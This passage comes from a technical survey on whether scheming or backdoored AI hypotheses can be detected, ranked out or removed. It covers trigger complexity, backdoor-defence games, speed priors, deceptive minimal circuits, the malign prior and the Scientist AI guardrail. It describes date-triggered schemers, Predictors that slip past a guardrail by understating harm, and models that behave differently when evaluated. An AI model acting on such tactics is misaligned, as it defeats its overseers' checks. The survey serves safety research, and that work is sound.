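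Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and coNP. One run can prove that a history makes h depart from f, but proving that a pattern is a trigger requires showing that it works for every setting of the other inputs. The problem is harder because one must both find a pattern and check it this way, and the check alone is coNP-complete. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can always find the answer with a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary network verifier.

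This matters most when there are many possible patterns. A century has only 36,525 dates, so a verifier looking for a date trigger could check every one. But a hundred black-or-white pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, which is too many to check individually. Wurm notes that existing detection tools therefore use rules of thumb to search candidate patterns.

Finding such a pattern doesn't prove that a network is scheming, either. If one input records a thunderstorm over the station, an honest network should forecast rain whatever the other instruments show.

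The proof depends on the finite list of values. If the pattern may contain any real numbers, the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but it is an open question whether it is as hard as the finite version. In an example from Wurm, a clean network appears to have a trigger because a value of one half, which no permitted pattern contains, switches off both a feature and its opposite. This may explain why tools that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

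### Transformers

Most large language models are *transformers*, networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and let each position draw on information from others. A deployed model reads a limited number of tokens at once and computes with numbers of limited precision. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to such a model, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. But there are still too many to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

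Limited precision doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying ordinary feedforward networks in finite-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

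*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues about idealised transformers in which each attention step selects exactly one position. They found that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it needs exponential amounts of memory in the worst case. Unlike the results about NP, this proof needs no unproved assumption to rule out a fast general method.

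Undecidability can return if a transformer reasons step by step without a limit. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the text can serve as working memory. Agarwal cites several proofs that transformers can carry out any computation under suitable conditions, including one by Li and Wang (2025) for transformers with a constant number of bits. So even with limited precision, some questions can be undecidable if the text can grow indefinitely. Adding a cap on the text's length keeps every question decidable, provided that the model can't store notes elsewhere and read them back. Answering those questions may still take too much computation.

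### Catching the trigger as it fires

A learner doesn't have to find every trigger in advance. It could also look at the question it is about to answer and check whether the hypothesis behaves suspiciously on it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a game between an attacker and a defender over a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs:

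1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws an input x\* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs, weighted by the distribution.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and must determine which pair it is.

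The defender can read the function's full description but never sees the original and altered functions side by side. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it before choosing f could give the two functions symmetrical roles, and the defender would then be unable to tell them apart.

When computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of outputs. The best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker alters. If d is 1,000 and the attacker alters one input in a billion, d × ε is one in a million.

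The defender relearns the function from a random sample of its outputs, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and uses what it learned to predict the output on the input in question. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

This works only if the class is limited enough for a false output to look out of place. The class of all ten-day tables with yes-or-no entries has d = 1,024, since it contains every combination of entries. Changing one entry changes the output on 1/1,024 of the inputs if all are equally likely, so d × ε = 1. The defender can do no better than guess, because a table with one false entry looks just like some other honest table.

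The defender also has to be fast. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for every class that a program can learn quickly from random examples, and found other classes that are easier to defend than to learn. The most natural example is decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and give an answer at the end of each branch. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the bits the tree checks on the given input and flag the input if there are too many.

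To see why, suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints. A random input has at most a 2⁻³¹ chance of reaching any given endpoint that is more than 30 questions deep, so its chance of reaching any of them is below one in a million. Now suppose the attacker may alter at most one input in 2⁶¹. The original and altered trees differ on every input that follows the same branch as the trigger in both trees. These inputs stay within the attacker's limit only if the two branches together contain at least 61 questions. The original branch almost certainly contains 30 or fewer, so the altered one contains at least 31, and counting the questions reveals the alteration.

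Circuits of polynomial size are expressive enough that, under cryptographic assumptions, they can contain hidden behaviour that no fast defender can detect. A defender with unlimited time could still succeed against sufficiently rare triggers. It is not known whether a fast defence exists for polynomial-size circuits of only logarithmic depth, meaning that signals pass through few gates in a row.

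These results suggest that a learner restricted to small decision trees could screen its hypotheses with almost no extra computation. But the defence assumes a random trigger, whereas in the malign-prior argument the agents inside a program choose the decisions on which they deceive. It also assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which are rare in real data.

### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

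In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their model, the attacker can choose the input on which the network gives a false answer, but not the truth about the world. The defence works only if that truth has a simple form.

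Suppose that the correct answer is close to a linear function of n measurements, and that a model supplied by a stranger is accurate on most inputs. To get a reliable answer for an input x\*, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x\*. The method for drawing them ensures that each one, taken alone, is a typical input.
2. Ask the model for its answers to both. They are probably accurate, even if the attacker has corrupted the answers at x\* and everywhere near it.
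3. Since the truth is almost linear, extend the line through the two answers to x\* and read off the value there.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The calculation doesn't use the model's own answer for x\*, so it doesn't matter whether that answer was false. The defender needs no new data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on n. Learning the linear function from scratch, by contrast, would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

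However, small errors grow when the line extends far. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n measurements, the basic method requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 measurements and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is 0.0005 percentage points. A refined version reduces this growth somewhat if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for true functions that are close to a polynomial. A third method produces a complete clean model if a few simple patterns in the input bits account for the true function, as they do for shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender uses the untrusted model only to find out which patterns matter, then estimates their strengths from fresh data. The final model is almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

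Like a wrapper that filters outputs, these methods give a guarantee for arbitrary programs without analysing any of them. They rely on an assumption about the world instead of a trusted predictor. If that assumption is wrong, they can erase true exceptions as well as false ones. For example, a model that has correctly learned that a rare combination of measurements breaks the linear rule would lose that knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind works without some assumption about the data. They call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could protect real systems. Nobody has shown that data about human behaviour are as simple as these methods assume.

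### From the worst case to trained systems

A hardness theorem shows that every method is slow on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are or whether training produces them. Exact verifiers already handle networks of moderate size, such as embedded controllers, even though the verifiers' worst-case running time is exponential.

However, the hard cases are not limited to a few finely tuned networks. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian that adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification of ReLU networks fast on average, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. But the noise is added to a network that an adversary chose, which is different from a network produced by training.

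Several recent papers draw much broader conclusions. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be all of sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). For hypothesis classes, soundness corresponds to exclusion and completeness to strong coverage. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a tractable test that achieves exclusion and only weak coverage.

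One of Agarwal's two main theorems also assumes too much. It argues that a fast verifier can run a system on only finitely many inputs, so some misaligned system will match an aligned one on all of them. This is true if the verifier sees only outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 for every number above a threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read the threshold can immediately tell whether the classifier is aligned.

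Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast but imprecise verification method could certify up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it only shows that one method is weak on a problem that isn't hard. The 32 units divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, and an exact verifier could check all of them very quickly.

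Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete by constructing a policy that is safe if and only if a given formula is true under every assignment. This is a standard worst-case result, but Yao then argues that safe AI is logically impossible, partly because safe policies form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being safe. Yet 186 of the 50,000 linear policies Yao sampled (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Linear policies are simpler than the networks in the measure-zero theorem, but the simulation does not support the theorem.

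Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that capable systems search for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. But the edge cases a capable system might search for are inputs on which a particular policy fails, while the theorem's worst cases are policies that are hard to verify. The argument is stronger against an attacker who designs the program, because they could deliberately make it hard to verify.

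Yao also holds that nobody can establish an error rate of one in a billion, which would still mean a failure about every 12 days at 1,000 decisions a second. This is too pessimistic for typical inputs, since three billion independent trials without an error would establish that rate with 95% confidence and would take 35 days at 1,000 trials a second. But they wouldn't establish it for a schemer, which can wait for a situation that the trials don't include.

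*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that checking even a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, though only for the worst specifications. It concludes that if P and PSPACE differ, no method can check some of these specifications faster than exponential time. But P differing from PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods, so methods slower than polynomial but faster than exponential could still exist.

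The paper's larger claim is about systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that no program can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. But the proof assumes a rewriting rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If the rule instead places every new version inside a fixed wrapper that blocks forbidden outputs, the system can keep changing what it computes, and every future version is guaranteed to comply. The paper counts such safeguards as a sacrifice of generality, but this wrapper excludes no function that already complies.

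## Ranking hypotheses by length, speed or rarity instead of excluding them

A learner that averages over hypotheses can tolerate some schemers if their combined weight is small. If schemers hold 0.1% of the weight, they can move the learner's forecast by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A learner that picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to weight, has a 0.1% chance of picking a schemer. Keeping that share small requires a reason to expect schemers to be longer, slower or rarer than honest hypotheses. The undecidability proofs don't rule out this approach, because it doesn't need a test that recognises schemers.

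### The smallest circuit for a task

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano looked for such a reason in the computation that scheming requires. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the one with the fewest logic gates, can be a schemer, and suspected that it can't. A schemer has to work out whether predicting well serves its aims. As long as it concludes that it does, a circuit without this reasoning makes the same predictions with fewer gates, and can't later reach the opposite conclusion.

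Choosing the smallest circuit that fits the data rules out the simplest schemers, those with a separate trigger that has never fired. Suppose all the data come from before 2030, and a circuit contains a gate that outputs 1 if the date is 2030 or later. This gate outputs 0 on all the data, so replacing it with a constant 0 saves a gate without changing any prediction on the data. The original circuit therefore wasn't the smallest. The same argument applies to any gate whose output stays the same on all the data. It doesn't rule out a circuit whose gates all contribute to its predictions on the data and together produce false predictions afterwards.

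The natural way to prove the general claim is to show how to turn any scheming circuit into a smaller honest one. Christiano points out that cryptographic obfuscation prevents this. It scrambles a circuit's inner workings without changing the function it computes, so no efficient procedure can find the schemer's reasoning and remove it. A proof might still show that a smaller honest circuit exists without giving a fast way to find it. Obfuscation usually makes a circuit much larger, so the smallest circuit is unlikely to be obfuscated, but this doesn't prove the claim.

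Christiano doubted that the question itself mattered much in practice, because almost all realistic learning methods also strongly favour simplicity. For example, many neural networks reuse weights in several places.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply similar reasoning to neural networks that learn to imitate people. Suppose one part of a network computes what a person would do, and a scheming part decides whether to pass the result on. During training it always does, so a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the scheming part's parameters for something more useful. The scheming part can do little to prevent this, because choosing whether to pass the result on gives it almost no control over how training adjusts many parameters.

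Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive. It is weaker if the two parts share parameters, although Cohen and Hutter expect the scheming to fade even then, much as a network trained on images and audio would lose its skill with audio if later training used only images. They also doubt that the scheming part would form the beliefs it needs, since nothing it has observed shows that its outputs affect anything after the current computation ends. However, language models can learn about their own training from text, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Developers usually also train such models by reinforcement learning, so these experiments don't directly test a pure imitator.

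### When the smallest circuit has to learn

Evan Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit can deceive. The argument rests on two assumptions:

- For some natural set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average works by searching for a good policy (a rule for choosing outputs) for whichever task it receives, and then running that policy.
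- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

We can now merge all the tasks into one, where each run starts in a situation from one of the original tasks and stays within that task. Average performance on the merged task is the same as average performance across the original set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. When a run starts in the bad task, this circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it. The merged task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

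For example, suppose each task is to forecast the weather in a different town from 1,000 days of local records. For a billion towns, a circuit that stored a separate predictor for each would be enormous, whereas a learning procedure uses the same gates for every town. If that procedure looks for the shortest program that fits the records, and for one town this program is a schemer, then the circuit's forecasts for that town are the schemer's. The deception comes from a program that the circuit finds while running, even though every gate in the circuit is necessary.

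The small-circuit requirement applies to the search procedure but not to the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves open whether some other training objective could solve it.

Readers of the post pointed out that the proof doesn't rely on any property of deception or require the circuit to search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has any given flaw on one of them, some single task has a smallest circuit with the same flaw. The conclusion about deception therefore depends entirely on the assumptions. One reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the finished policy from the start. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks while a learning procedure doesn't, and gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve. With enough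 curves, a table seems unlikely to be smaller than a procedure that descends step by step.

That makes the first assumption plausible for large and varied sets of tasks. The second assumption repeats the original worry about simple programs, but applies it to the search for simple policies within Hubinger's construction. If that search never finds a schemer, the construction produces no deceptive circuit. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't be the whole solution but might be part of one.

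### Speed priors

Unlike a simplicity prior, a *speed prior* also penalises programs for the time they take. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a variant with a simpler formula. Their prior S_Kt gives a record x the weight

S_Kt(x) = the sum, over every program p that prints x, of 2^(−length of p) ÷ (number of steps p takes to print x)

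Doubling the running time therefore lowers a program's rank as much as adding one bit of length. In Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, length matters more. Each program contributes roughly 2^(−2 × length) ÷ steps, so one extra bit reduces its contribution as much as quadrupling the running time.

Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes 2⁶⁰ steps to reproduce the data, or about 37 years at a billion steps a second. Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps, or about a microsecond.

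| Prior | Weight of A (short, slow) | Weight of B (long, fast) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ | A leads by a factor of about a billion |
| S_Kt | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | B leads by a factor of about a million |
| S_Fast | 2⁻²⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁷⁰ | A leads by a factor of about a thousand |

Even the two speed priors disagree about which program to trust, so the exact formula matters.

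With S_Kt, all the programs that take more than t steps to print a record together contribute at most 1/t to the record's weight. This gives some protection without inspecting programs. An honest 100-bit program that reproduces the data in 2⁴⁰ steps contributes 2⁻¹⁴⁰. All programs slower than 2¹⁶⁰ steps, including schemers, together contribute at most a millionth as much. Simulating the evolution of intelligent life from the beginning of a universe could easily take more than 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) steps.

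A speed penalty barely affects a schemer that runs about as fast as an honest program. If comparing the date with a stored one makes the double g 10% slower than f, the penalty adds only log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits to f's lead. The penalty also grows slowly for schemers that do a lot of planning. It would cancel the 30 to 40 bits that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* attributes to the anthropic update only if the schemer ran a billion to a trillion times longer than its honest rival.

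A speed penalty helps only if scheming takes more computation than honesty. A 2022 review, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, gives an argument that it does. A deceptive model has to work out what its trainers want as well as pursue its own goal, and a steep enough penalty might favour models that don't do this extra work. The review cites Hubinger's learning circuits as the rebuttal. It also describes a case in which honesty may be slower. Suppose one program reports what a complex model has worked out, and another only says what a human would believe. The honest report could take any amount of computation, so a speed penalty might favour the program that imitates a human.

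*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned combination of the two penalties could largely prevent malign hypotheses from winning on prior weight. It sets aside another route to deception, in which a model happens to acquire a wrong goal during training, becomes aware of its situation and then protects that goal. A prior ranks finished hypotheses, so it doesn't determine which one training reaches first. Penalising running time also has no effect on which weights training selects in a standard feedforward network, because the network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights or input.

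### What a speed prior fails to learn

True explanations that take a long time to compute also lose weight. Suppose A is the true explanation, and B only happens to fit the data so far but has a 20-bit lead under S_Kt. The learner gives B more weight until B makes mistakes. If correcting each mistake adds 10 bits to B's program, the two are tied after two mistakes, and A leads after the third.

The learner may never recover if the true explanation gets slower as the record grows. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps to reproduce n days of data loses one bit of weight every day. A program that merely stores the record loses weight at the same rate, because it gets one bit longer every day, so the true explanation ranks hardly higher than a list of past weather. An honest hypothesis that simulates the universe from its physical laws may also be too slow, which leaves faster approximations to compete.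 A program that reasons its way to good approximations might be shorter than one that lists them, and a program that reasons could have aims.

Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt nevertheless learns every data source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. If such a program takes n³ steps for n days, its speed penalty is 3 × log₂ n bits, or about 30 bits after a thousand days and 60 after a million. This is small compared with the evidence that accumulates in that time.

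Let L be the total loss expected over n days for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The loss for each day lies between 0 and 1, and could be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a correct one. The speed prior's expected extra loss is then at most

2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. If D is 20 after 10,000 days and the informed forecaster makes 1,000 errors, the speed prior makes at most 40 + 2√20,000 ≈ 323 more. If the data follow a fixed rule without any randomness, the informed forecaster makes no errors, and the speed prior makes at most 2D. Filan and colleagues put the bounds within a logarithmic factor of those for Solomonoff's prior, though the constants depend on the source, so nobody can work out D in advance without knowing it.

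The bound limits the number of errors but not their timing. One of the 323 extra errors could fall on the only day when an important decision depends on the forecast.

| Prior | What it provably learns | Time needed to approximate it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | Every computable source | No program can compute it |
| S_Kt | Sources with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time | At most doubly exponential, but more than polynomial |
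| S_Fast | Sequences without randomness that a program can compute in polynomial time | At most exponential, but more than polynomial |

Neither speed prior can in general be approximated in polynomial time, by a version of Putnam's diagonal argument. If a program could approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, another polynomial-time program could produce a sequence on which the approximation gets every bit wrong. But the loss bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence. Both priors take less time to compute if the data follow a rule that a program can compute in polynomial time. S_Fast then takes polynomial time, and S_Kt takes exponential time. Filan and colleagues left open whether S_Fast also learns random sources, and suspected that it doesn't do so as well as S_Kt.

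### Do hidden goals cost extra bits?

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI relied on length and gave two reasons to expect the prior to favour theories without hidden goals. First, a theory in Scientist AI is a set of causal mechanisms, and adding an agent with goals takes extra bits. Ten bits of instructions for the agent would cut the theory's prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and elaborate scheming would presumably take many more bits. Second, the additions would tend to make the theory's predictions worse, especially since the network that approximates them has limited capacity and planning would use some of it. The proposal called this a double penalty but said the threat needed more research.

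The arithmetic is right for a schemer that consists of an honest theory with an agent added. In the malign-prior argument, however, the agents evolve inside a simulated world, so their goals add no bits to the program, and the whole program might be shorter than any honest theory of the same data. The ranking then depends on the total lengths of two unrelated programs, and the number of bits it takes to add an agent to the honest one doesn't determine which is shorter.

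Even for added agents, the penalty applies to each schemer separately, and there may be many of them. Suppose a date trigger takes 10 bits for the comparison and the flip, plus 20 bits for the date. Each such schemer then has 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of the honest program's weight. But 20 bits can specify 2²⁰ different dates, so all these schemers together have 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the honest program's weight. A learner that averages is still fairly safe on the first trigger date, because only one of the schemers turns that day. A learner that picks a single hypothesis in proportion to weight has about a one in a thousand chance of picking one that will eventually turn.

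### Simulated beings or direct sampling

Cohen and Hutter dispute the claim that hostile agents provide a short route to the data. (Michael Cohen is also an author of both Scientist AI papers.) In the version of the malign-prior argument that they attack, the inhabitants of a simulated world can't know which learner is using their world as a hypothesis. They therefore choose, at random, a data stream that feeds important and exploitable decisions, broadcast it, and hope that some learner is trying to explain exactly that stream. Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of a record of human behaviour:

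- *Plain:* how our world works, and where on Earth the record comes from.
- *Sampling:* what makes a world important and exploitable, which of those worlds contains Earth, and where on Earth the record comes from.
- *Broadcast:* a world whose inhabitants broadcast records from important and exploitable worlds, which of those worlds they chose, and where on Earth the record comes from.

They argue that the sampling explanation is much simpler than the broadcast one, because it draws from the same distribution without any inhabitants. It is also harmless, since nobody in it has a reason to change the output. Both explanations need the same number of bits to point to the right place on Earth, so Cohen and Hutter consider it a mistake in Christiano's original presentation to treat the length of that pointer as an opening for the inhabitants.

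Suppose it takes m bits to define an important and exploitable world, b bits to specify the inhabitants' world and how to read its output, and k bits to pick out the record on Earth. The sampling explanation then takes m + k bits and the broadcast explanation takes b + k, so the inhabitants have an advantage only if b is smaller than m. A defender of the malign-prior argument can reply that this is quite possible, because a programmer would have to spell out what "important" and "exploitable" mean, whereas the inhabitants work it out as the simulation runs.

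Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligent inhabitants wouldn't necessarily broadcast. They would also have to be willing to commit resources to a project whose success they could never verify. If only one suitable simple world in a thousand had such inhabitants, singling it out would add about 10 bits to b. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who finds the broadcast explanation simpler should also believe it about their own lifetime of observations. Nobody has written out either description as a program, so the comparison rests on judgment. Their argument still shows that defenders have to compare the broadcast explanation with both the sampling explanation and the plain one.

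### The Scientist AI guardrail

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues instead ask how often training would produce a dangerous Predictor. The answer depends partly on a *guardrail*, a rule for when the system may release a forecast. The designers describe a harmful event H in words, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. For each forecast, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the forecast and the probability of H if it withholds it. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If releasing the forecast would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the system returns "no prediction" instead.

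A guardrail with α = 1 withholds a forecast that would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the log-odds of harm increase by about 2.3. The rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may not be true for forecasts such as medical warnings.

Forecasts that each pass the guardrail could still cause harm together. If a thousand forecasts each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the total increase of 10 would turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. They leave the designers of a concrete system to show that the limit on each forecast keeps the total below A_safe.

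Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that consistently underestimates harm can get its answers past it.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell,

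and it holds at every step of training. To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into narrow *loss bands*. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the honest posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule.

- R_shell is the rarity factor. Among randomly initialised Predictors, before any training, take the fraction in each loss band that is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
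- C_bad is the enrichment factor. At every step of training and in every loss band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was in that band before training.

Suppose there are three bands, with high, medium and low loss, and that before training the dangerous fractions are 1, 4 and 2 in a billion. R_shell is the largest of these, 4 in a billion. If training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band by at most 50, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 50 × 4 ÷ 10⁹, or one in five million. Training normally moves Predictors from high loss to low loss, but the bound still holds because the overall dangerous fraction is an average of the fractions in the bands, and none of those exceeds 50 × R_shell. If training could multiply a fraction by a billion, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

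The proof consists only of this averaging, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one assumes that C_bad exists. The important question is whether the two factors are small.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. To allow this, the Predictor must misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

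The fraction depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. A Predictor that follows the rule "from 2030 onwards, report no risk" makes all 10,000 errors because of that one rule. If the rule adds 30 bits, and random Predictors follow rules roughly as often as a simplicity prior suggests, the fraction is nearer one in a billion for each trigger date. If training samples few questions set after 2030, the rule adds little loss, so these Predictors can fall in the same band as harmless ones.

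The paper's appendix gives a geometric version of the rarity argument. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, and assumes that harm requires a large part of the arrow to lie in m particular dimensions. If every direction is equally likely, the expected share is m ÷ d. With m = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 1%, and the probability of a share of 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹. In the paper, d is roughly the number of possible questions, which is far larger than 1,000. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of real networks needn't be equally likely to point in every direction. Harm can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks of similar loss share.

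The same appendix replaces the two factors with a bound for each band:

dangerous fraction ≤ e^(training effect + initialisation effect + log of the number of harmful patterns − rarity)

With invented values of 20, 5, 30 and 100, the exponent is −45 and the fraction is at most about 3 in 10²⁰. If the rarity term were 50 instead of 100, the exponent would be +5 and the bound would be above 1, so it would not limit the fraction at all.

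### Why training might not favour them

The argument for a small C_bad depends on *consequence-invariance*, the requirement that training never favour a Predictor because of what deploying it would cause. Formally, a consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answer to a question when futures that the prior treats as interchangeable are swapped throughout it.

In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and forecasting "up" makes "up" more likely. Positive and negative numbers mirror each other. If a consequence-invariant Predictor pushes the number towards +5 from one side, it must push equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored positions, so it can't steer the number to +5 from everywhere. It can still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but not every imperfect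 Predictor along the way. They say this requirement is strong and hard to test from outside, though they believe designers could build an objective that satisfies it.

If training receives no signal about consequences, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, when a feature it favours, such as gradient size, happens to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features predict stand-ins for danger among Predictors with similar losses.

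Accidental enrichment could still be very large. Random Predictors may make scattered errors, whereas training tends to produce Predictors whose errors have common causes. This shift would greatly increase the fraction with coordinated errors, even if training never rewarded harm. If R_shell were 10^−20,000, an enrichment of 10^19,990 would leave a probability of one in ten billion, but a further factor of 10^10 would make the bound useless. A tiny R_shell is therefore weak evidence of safety without an estimate of C_bad.

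| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If C_bad limits the enrichment in every band, the bound holds | Proved |
| The honest posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is tiny for serious harms | Argued from the coordination that such harms require |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a training signal about consequences |
| A practical training method can be consequence-invariant | Expected, but not shown |
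| The honest posterior stays below A_safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. They propose that red teams search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Random sampling helps little in the bands that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never has the low loss of a trained one.

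They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the Predictor converges to the honest posterior, and the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. The result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops early, as all real training does.

### A strategic actor in the posterior

The malign-prior argument suggests that the honest posterior itself might explain the data by means of a hidden strategic actor. Bengio and colleagues give three answers:

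- The posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one, because Bayes' rule gives it no goal for its own outputs to serve.
- If such an explanation dominated, people could discover it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. It would also make the guardrail more cautious, because a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent assigns a high probability to the harm that the agent would do.
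- If the malicious process is instead hidden in the network's weights, its false answers are departures from the posterior, and the bound covers them.

The point about caution holds when the hypothesis predicts the harm. Suppose the posterior gives 1% of its weight to a hypothesis that puts the chance of a strategic actor using a certain forecast to cause H at 50%. The other hypotheses put the chance of H at 1 in 10,000 whether or not the system releases the forecast. If the actor can't cause H without the forecast, releasing it raises the overall chance of H from 1 in 10,000 to about 51 in 10,000. The log-odds rise by about 3.9, so a guardrail with α = 1 withholds the forecast.

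In a scheming hypothesis of the kind in the malign-prior argument, the inhabitants control the hypothesis's output, so they can make it report a very low probability when someone asks about H. With 1% of the weight, the hypothesis would barely affect the average, but with 99% it would pull the estimate close to its own false figure, and the guardrail would release the forecast.

Scientist AI has some protection that a mixture of arbitrary programs lacks, because it has to express its explanations as statements in ordinary or formal language that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could encode beliefs that never appear in such statements, and rely on the bound for those. But the bound can't detect a posterior dominated by schemers. The posterior is both the training target and the measure of danger, so a Predictor that faithfully reproduced the schemers' low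 estimates of harm would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior and not to the true state of the world, and that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

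## How many programs partial tests can settle

Ranking leaves schemers in the class and relies on them having little weight. A test can exclude them and still halt on every program if it can answer "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and its "safe" answers are always correct. A learner that admits only programs marked "safe" loses every honest program marked "unknown". The impossibility proofs show that such programs always exist, but not how common they are. Most of the evidence on how common they are concerns halting, which people have studied far more than any property close to honesty.

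### Almost all machines, in one model

A *Turing machine* is a very simple computer. A head moves along a tape of cells. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a table of rules specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

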